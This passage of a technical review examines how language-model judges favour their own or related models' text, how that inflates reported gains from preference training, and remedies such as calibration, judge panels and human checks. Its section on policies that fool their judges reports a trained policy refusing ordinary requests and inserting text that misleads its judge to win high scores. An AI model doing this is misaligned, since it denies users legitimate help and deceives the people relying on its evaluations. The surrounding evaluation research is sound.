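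The team then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each new prompt, and each reward model picked its favorite. People judged the picks against answers from text-davinci-003, also in both formats. These are the gains in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer:

| How people evaluated | Picks by the ratings model | Picks by the comparisons model |
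|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Rating single answers | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

The reward model trained on comparisons was 5.9 points ahead when people compared answers, but 0.7 points behind when they rated answers one at a time. People gave more ties when rating, which would shrink a lead somewhat but not eliminate it. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator and when the team fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers.

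This overlap differs from family preference because the human evaluators are not related to GPT-3.5. Comparing two answers side by side draws attention to different qualities than rating one, and a policy optimized for those qualities does better when the evaluation uses the same format. Sharma and colleagues used the same prompt template for labels and final scores, so some of their gains from AI feedback may also come from this effect. The experiment with human evaluators is also good evidence that AI feedback produces real gains, because people preferred the selected answers in both formats.

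### Policies that fool their judges

The gains discussed so far could be too high by some number of points, but in one recent experiment nearly the whole score was an error. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained critics to imitate the evaluator, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The critics were smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reproduce those scores and then used to train policies with GRPO. Some critics gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first, having learned from the evaluator's own written reasoning.

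Policies trained by critics that gave immediate scores eventually earned close to the maximum from the critic, while their scores from the evaluator peaked and then collapsed. A larger critic only delayed this familiar failure. Policies trained by reasoning critics looked much better, with evaluator scores that rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed steeply.

A Llama 3.1 8B policy learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. The researchers checked more than 100 examples and found that it did this consistently. GPT-oss-120B kept giving these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behavior.

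The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. On the creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, which put it just above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3. On the harder technical prompts it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, whose critic compared pairs of answers, used a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. People who asked for a story would presumably prefer almost any story to these answers, so most of the creative-writing score must be judge error.

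An exploit differs from favoritism, in which a judge gives extra credit to text from related models whether or not anyone trained for it. A policy finds an exploit by trial and error, and the exploit works because the judge has a weakness, not because the judge and the policy are related. This one worked on a judge that had no part in the training, used a different format and was given different prompts. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-oss-120B both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't establish that the exploit would work on a judge from another company.

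Overlap between critic and evaluator still matters because it affects whether they share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues trained another reasoning critic on the evaluator's scores alone, without its written reasoning. It agreed with the evaluator almost as well as the original critic of the same size (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But the policies trained with it exploited weaknesses only in the critic, and the evaluator gave them low scores. Two critics with nearly the same agreement rate can therefore lead to opposite results, so a high rate doesn't show whether a policy that exploits the critic will also exploit the evaluator.

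Exploits also limit what a second judge can reveal. If the same exploit works on both judges, $\Delta b$ is large for both and the difference between them is near zero. Anyone who had used GPT-4.1 to check GPT-oss-120B's scores would have concluded that the gain was real.

### Gains that survived other judges

Two studies re-scored improvements with judges from other model families and found that most or all of the gain remained. Both optimized a model's prompt without changing its weights.

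Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, used Llama 3.3 70B to write candidate prompts, choose between them and score the final answers from 1 to 5. On a set of questions asking for descriptions, their method beat another prompt optimizer by 0.18 points. When they gave the same answers to four judges from other companies, the margin was 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average is 0.15, which is 0.03 below the original margin, so about a sixth of that margin might come from overlap. The estimated share ranges from none to half, depending on the judge.

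A large bias was unlikely in this test because the judges could check each answer against a reference answer, which left less room for subjective judgment. The rival optimizer also chose its prompts with a language-model judge, so the effects of any habits both methods had picked up would cancel out when their scores were compared. Ten people also compared answers to 20 questions on which Llama had scored the two methods differently, and on average 87% of them preferred the answer Llama had scored higher.

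Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, improved the instructions of a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations. OpenAI models proposed the changes and judged the results. The agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 new tasks. On 12 of these tasks, which Claude Opus 4.8 also judged, the gain was larger with Claude (0.129) than with the OpenAI judges (0.069).

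Based on the spread of results on the full set, a gain measured on only 12 tasks has a standard error of about 0.09, so neither figure is clearly different from zero. The result is evidence against a gain that appears only when OpenAI's models are the judges, but it can't show that the gain is larger under an outside judge. Prompt selection, a more ordinary problem, had a bigger effect in this study. The gain was 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select the best prompt, more than two and a half times the gain on new tasks. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to choosing the best prompt using a small sample and a noisy judge.

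Training a model's weights may add more bias than rewriting its prompt. A prompt can tell a model to put its answer first, but training can also shift thousands of small wording choices that nobody would think to specify. Evidence on trained weights is harder to find. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents for social conversations such as negotiations, with GPT-4o as the main evaluator. Its method, AMPO, also beat GRPO when Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B did the scoring. This supports ranking AMPO above GRPO, but any bias that both methods increased equally would not show up in the comparison.

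*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) describes a model that ranks products in online shopping searches. Qwen and Gemma models labeled its training data. They also helped label the test data, along with a DeepSeek model that had no part in the training. The ranker's advantage was larger on test pairs that Qwen and Gemma decided without DeepSeek, as would be expected if it had only learned their quirks, but some advantage remained on pairs where DeepSeek voted. The developers conclude that matching the training judges can't account for all of the gain but may account for some. That conclusion is cautious, but the test is weak because Qwen and Gemma may also have voted on the pairs where DeepSeek did.

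Gains from preference optimization look smaller on tests that don't depend on a judge's overall verdict. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that preference optimization could improve every factor the researchers measured, but that the effect was very small on all of them except the judge's score. The judge may reward polish and little else, or preference optimization may mainly improve tone, clarity and helpfulness, which people value and other tests don't capture. Human evaluation is the natural way to decide between these explanations, and where researchers have used it, as in Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment, people also found gains from AI feedback.

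Few published studies directly measure how much overlap between the judge and the policy inflates reported gains. A direct test would score one policy before and after DPO or RLAIF, using a related judge, an unrelated judge and human evaluators on the same prompts. Experiments with human evaluators rarely include a related judge, and most studies that re-score outputs with other judges compare two methods after training.

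### When the policy is its own critic

In self-rewarding training, the critic and the policy are the same model. The model writes several answers, scores them, trains on the resulting preferences and then repeats the process with the updated model in both roles.

Plain self-preference does less harm here than one might expect. The policy wrote every answer it is scoring, so a bonus for authorship cancels. What doesn't cancel is a preference for some of its own answers over others because they are more typical of it. Suppose the policy scores an answer by its quality $q$ plus $\kappa$ times the log-probability it gives that answer. With a penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the current policy, the best policy after one more round is

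$$\pi_{n+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_n(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \kappa/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the answers are equally good, the last factor has no effect, and each round raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1. If $\kappa$ is half of $\beta$, a policy that opens 60% of its answers with a summary will do so in 80% of them after three rounds, even though there is no evidence that readers like the summaries. Factual errors can persist in a similar way, because a policy that assigns a wrong answer high probability will also reward it.

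The evaluator determines whether any of this inflates the reported gain. An unrelated judge or a group of people would find no improvement in the example unless they happened to prefer summaries. If the policy also graded its own final answers, its score would rise simply because those answers had become more typical of its own writing. The effect of using an evaluator from the same family would fall somewhere between these two cases.

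### How large the inflation could be

Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 15 preference methods, using labels from the same reward model. DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 24.8% to 41.2%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.6% to 32.6%. Their critic and evaluator came from different families, so gains of 9 to 16 points are possible without family overlap between the two. The differences between methods were much smaller, with a median gap of 0.6 points between neighbors when all 15 are ranked by length-controlled win rate. Awuni and colleagues report a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbors in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard, compared with the 6.7-point lift they measured for a judge's own family.

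For a policy trained only on a judge's labels, Li and colleagues' results are consistent with inflation of between zero and about 4 points. An inflation of 1.4 points on AlpacaEval would be less than a tenth of a gain like DPO's on that benchmark, while 3.9 points on Arena-Hard would be more than two fifths. Biases that most judges share, such as a preference for longer answers, could add a few more points, which neither the leakage score nor a second judge would detect.

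A policy that imitated the judge's text could have a much larger advantage, though the size of that advantage depends heavily on the judge. Compared with human votes, Llama 3.3 did not consistently favor its own student, while GPT-4o gave its student an extra 5 or 6 points and Gemini 1.5 gave its student an extra 13 to 19. Gemini's increase is larger than the whole gain from DPO in Tang and Feng's experiment. If a policy has found an exploit, its advantage has no useful upper limit.

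Rankings of training methods are less reliable than gains over a starting point. Two methods that use the same labels will share much of the bias, and the shared part cancels when they are compared. But one method may push the policy further toward the critic's preferences than the other. If a judge picks the answer with some feature 60% of the time when quality is equal, a method that puts the feature in an additional 10% of the policy's answers gains one point from that alone. That is more than the median gap between neighbors in Tang and Feng's ranking. A 15-point gain from a critic's labels is therefore probably mostly real if the policy is still doing what users ask, while a one-point lead over another method could come entirely from overlap.

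## Ways to reduce or expose the distortion

A team that has to keep a related judge can change its instructions, its reasoning or the text it reads. Li and colleagues tested remedies of this kind on pairs of answers that people had already compared, taken from MT-Bench and two other collections. They wanted to reduce favoritism by GPT-4, and they called the answer it might favor the target. Their measure, *Error Bias*, is the difference between two error rates:

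$$\text{Error Bias} = \frac{N(\text{judge picks target, people prefer other})}{N(\text{people prefer other})} - \frac{N(\text{judge picks other, people prefer target})}{N(\text{people prefer target})}.$$

If a judge picks the target in 30% of the pairs the target should lose, and rejects it in 12% of the pairs it should win, the Error Bias is 18 percentage points. A judge that makes both errors at the same rate scores zero.

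| Remedy | Error Bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instruction not to favor its own text | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different contexts | 7.3 |

Li and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error for these figures, so differences of a point or two may be noise. A lower figure also doesn't guarantee a better judge. If a remedy made half the verdicts random, it would halve the Error Bias while adding mistakes.

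The starting value of 17.8 is also uncertain, because the paper describes the pairs in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4 or a related model, such as Vicuna. According to the appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, GPT-4's answer would usually deserve to win, and a few wrong human labels could produce most of the Error Bias. For example, suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 80% of pairs and 5% of the labels are wrong. Then about 17% of its labeled losses are really wins, while only 1% of its labeled wins are really losses, so a perfect judge would have an Error Bias of 16 points.

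Telling a judge not to favor its own text made no clear difference. A judge can follow such an instruction only if it can identify the answers it might favor, and judges in the leakage experiments couldn't identify their students' answers.

### Why paraphrasing didn't help

Paraphrasing failed here, although neutralizing style had roughly halved the leakage score for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Those students shared a base model and training prompts, so style accounted for much of the difference between them. Answers from Vicuna and an unrelated model can also differ in accuracy, detail and length, and a paraphrase keeps most of those differences. It mainly changes wording, which had mattered least in the earlier experiment.

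The human labels also apply only to the original answers. If a paraphrase drops the detail that made people prefer the original, a judge that correctly gives the paraphrase a lower score will appear to be wrong.

The choice of paraphrasing model also matters. Mahbub and Feng found that a judge favored its own wrong answer more when it had paraphrased the competing model's answer. An unrelated model is a safer choice, but it adds a generation step for every answer and may blur real differences in quality.

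### Reasoning before the verdict

On tasks with answer keys, Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning. Judges that reasoned step by step were less likely to prefer their own wrong answer to a correct one. Judges that wrote long chains of reasoning were even less likely to do so, but these were different models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning length wasn't the only difference.

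Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of ordinary step-by-step reasoning with their matched control. The table averages their results for five judges, two from Llama and three from Qwen. It shows how often the judges picked a wrong answer over a right one, depending on who wrote the wrong answer.

| Task | Own, no reasoning | Own, with reasoning | Others', no reasoning | Others', with reasoning |
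|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 28.4% |
| MMLU | 56.3% | 60.2% | 43.5% | 57.6% |
| MBPP+ | 30.9% | 28.7% | 26.1% | 26.6% |

On MATH500, reasoning helped the judges reject other models' wrong solutions but hardly helped them reject their own, so the gap between the two rejection rates widened. On MMLU, the gap nearly closed, but only because the judges accepted more wrong answers from all models when they reasoned. The raw average of self-preference rose on MMLU, as Roytburg and colleagues report, but the surplus over the control fell for all five judges.

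The runs with reasoning include between 1.5 and 12 times as many wrong answers, so the different sample may account for some of these changes. Still, the results give little reason to expect reasoning to reliably remove self-preference. Reasoning also takes more compute, because the judge has to write an explanation instead of a single letter.

### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues tried a more structured prompt. The judge picks the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that wins at least three is chosen overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than it can sway five specific choices.

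They tested this on four models that had strongly favored their own answers. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning sometimes slightly increased self-preference.

Most of the improvement came from one model. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The overall average reduction was 31.5%, so the other three models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) must have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team averaged. That is a drop of 2 to 3.5 points, compared with a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single model. The team also chose these models because their measured bias was high, and such scores tend to fall somewhat on a second measurement even without a remedy.

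The method needs only a new prompt, though the longer verdicts make each comparison more expensive. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would help a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was biased against its own answers.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer can also leave the judge alone and adjust its verdicts. If the judge gives the target a probability $P$ of being better, calibration subtracts an estimated bias $b$ on the log-odds scale:

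$$\log\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \log\frac{P}{1-P} - b.$$

With $b = 0.5$, a 60% preference for the target becomes 48%, which reverses the verdict.

Li and colleagues tested two versions. Automatic calibration, which estimates a single $b$ from the judge's probabilities on a held-out set and applies it everywhere, raised Error Bias from 17.8 to 20.7. A likely weakness is that the judge's average lean toward the target reflects both favoritism and real differences in quality, which its probabilities alone can't separate. If the target's answers in the held-out set are mostly worse, the judge will lean against them, and the correction will then favor the target.

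Contextual calibration estimates a separate $b$ from held-out examples similar to the comparison being judged. It cut Error Bias to 7.3, by far the largest improvement in the test. But it needs a suitable held-out set for every kind of comparison. A correction that works for Vicuna's answers may also fail for a newly trained policy, because the held-out examples don't contain its typical output patterns.

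Regression adjustment uses a regression like the one in *Play Favorites* to estimate the extra credit a judge gives to its own answers and those of its family, then subtracts it. When noise in the human scores makes good models look favored, the correction removes credit they earned. The regression also has no term for students (models trained on the judge's outputs), and adding one would require knowing each model's teacher.

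With one judge and no outside measure of quality, no regression can separate a policy's quality from the judge's favoritism toward it, because any split between the two fits the data equally well. Separating them requires human scores, an answer key or more judges.

### An unrelated judge or a panel

Replacing the evaluator with an unrelated model avoids the need to estimate the bias. The replacement should come from a different provider than the teacher and critic, because judges also favored student models taught by closely related models. If scores from two OpenAI judges show the same gain, both judges may have rewarded the same change in style.

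A panel dilutes the influence of a judge related to the model being scored. If one judge in four gives a model 8 extra points and the panel averages its scores, the model gains 2. A panel can also offset favoritism by including one judge from each competing model family, but the offset is imperfect when some judges favor their own family more than others do. A student model can also keep an advantage if the panel includes a judge from its teacher's family but none from the family of its rival's teacher.

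Awuni and colleagues measured how often the choice of judges changes the verdict. Panels in which one judge came from a candidate's family reached a different verdict from a balanced reference panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Using only Qwen's judge changed 22.1% of verdicts, and using only Gemma's changed 58.3%. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4%.

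These figures measure how unstable the verdicts are, not how many are wrong. On the pairs where two annotators agreed, the judges matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. Some of the changes may have brought the result closer to what people preferred.

Judges from different companies can also make the same mistakes. If $k$ equally good judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

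$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.7. This covers errors that vary from prompt to prompt. A taste that all five share, such as one for long answers, doesn't shrink however many judges vote. Yue and Vance's policies ran into this when a majority of five judges kept rejecting the same correct capitals.

Cost is the other drawback. Qian, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, in *JudgePanel* (2026), call panels of large models too expensive for routine use, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write out a whole panel discussion by itself. The training data was about 8,500 panel discussions whose final verdict matched a human label. The model chose the better answer in 74.5% of the pairs on JudgeBench, a difficult test for judges, and in 77.9% after further training on a few hundred labeled examples.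 Neither figure measures self-preference or family preference. The model belongs to the Qwen family and was trained on text written by the panel, so this single judge may carry the preferences of several related models.

### Swapping the order can hide favoritism

Asking a judge about each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 42.1% for the Qwen judge, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

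Random indecision can't explain a rate above 50%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, independently of the order, the two verdicts disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5.$$

If a judge picks the first answer with probability $q$ based on position alone, swapping the order changes its winner with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which rises toward 1 as this habit strengthens. Gemma's rate of changing winners corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

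If a judge's verdict flips when the two answers swap places, averaging the verdicts from both orders produces a tie. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it also removes any preference the judge would have shown for its own model family on that pair. If position decides the verdict on 80% of pairs and the judge favors its own family by 20 points on the rest, the average shows a preference of only 4 points. A newer version of the judge that was less affected by position would look more biased, even if its family preference had stayed the same.

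When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with a consistent winner, the average family lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They caution that this isn't a corrected estimate, because the selection changes the mix of judges and leaves out the hardest pairs to decide. The reversal rate is still worth reporting with any panel result, because a small family preference means little if the judge contradicted itself on most pairs.

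### Checking a subsample against people or an answer key

Human labels on some of the prompts can expose biases that all the judges share. The simplest correction takes the judge's win rate on the full benchmark and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the subsample. If people and the judge agree on a share $a$ of $n$ pairs, without ties, the standard error of that difference is at most

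$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{n}}.$$

If the judge and human raters agree on 80% of 100 labeled pairs, using those labels to correct the judge's win rate gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The human labels alone would give a standard error of up to 5 points, so the judge's verdicts on hundreds of other prompts add little precision. A hundred labels can reveal a bias as large as Gemini 1.5's toward its student models, but they are too few to confirm a gain of two or three points.

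Human labels are used more efficiently when people compare the trained model with its starting point, because every label then helps measure the improvement. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Yang and colleagues estimated the cost of human scoring by assuming three annotators per item, two to three minutes per judgment and pay of $25 an hour. At those rates, 400 comparisons would cost $1,000 to $1,500. Scoring all 2,000 answers in their study with two language models cost $77.81.

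Annotators need checking too. Awuni and colleagues dropped one of their three annotators, who had agreed poorly with the other two, given nearly uniform confidence ratings and left no notes.

Scoring against an answer key avoids disagreements between annotators and costs almost nothing, but only some tasks have an answer key. Leakage was weakest on mathematics, so a judge that passes a check on math problems could still inflate scores for essays or advice.

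### What to report with a gain

A paper that reports a gain from preference optimization or RLAIF could make the overlap visible with a few additions:

1. Name the exact version of the teacher, critic and evaluator, and the model that wrote the rival answers. For a public dataset, list the models that wrote or labeled it, including earlier teachers where the developers know them.
2. Score both the starting model and the trained model with an unrelated judge, on the same prompts and in both orders. Scoring only the trained model can't show whether the bias grew during training.
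3. Report the gain from each judge, the difference between the two gains, and each judge's reversal rate. To get a margin of error for the difference, resample whole prompts and keep all the verdicts on each prompt together.
4. Where the judge's token probabilities are available, report how predictable the answers were to it before and after training. A large increase is a warning that familiarity may have contributed to the gain.
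5. Have people compare the starting and trained models on a few hundred prompts, or use an answer key where the task has one.

Scoring a model on Arena-Hard cost roughly $20 in 2024, so scoring both models with a second judge would add about $40.
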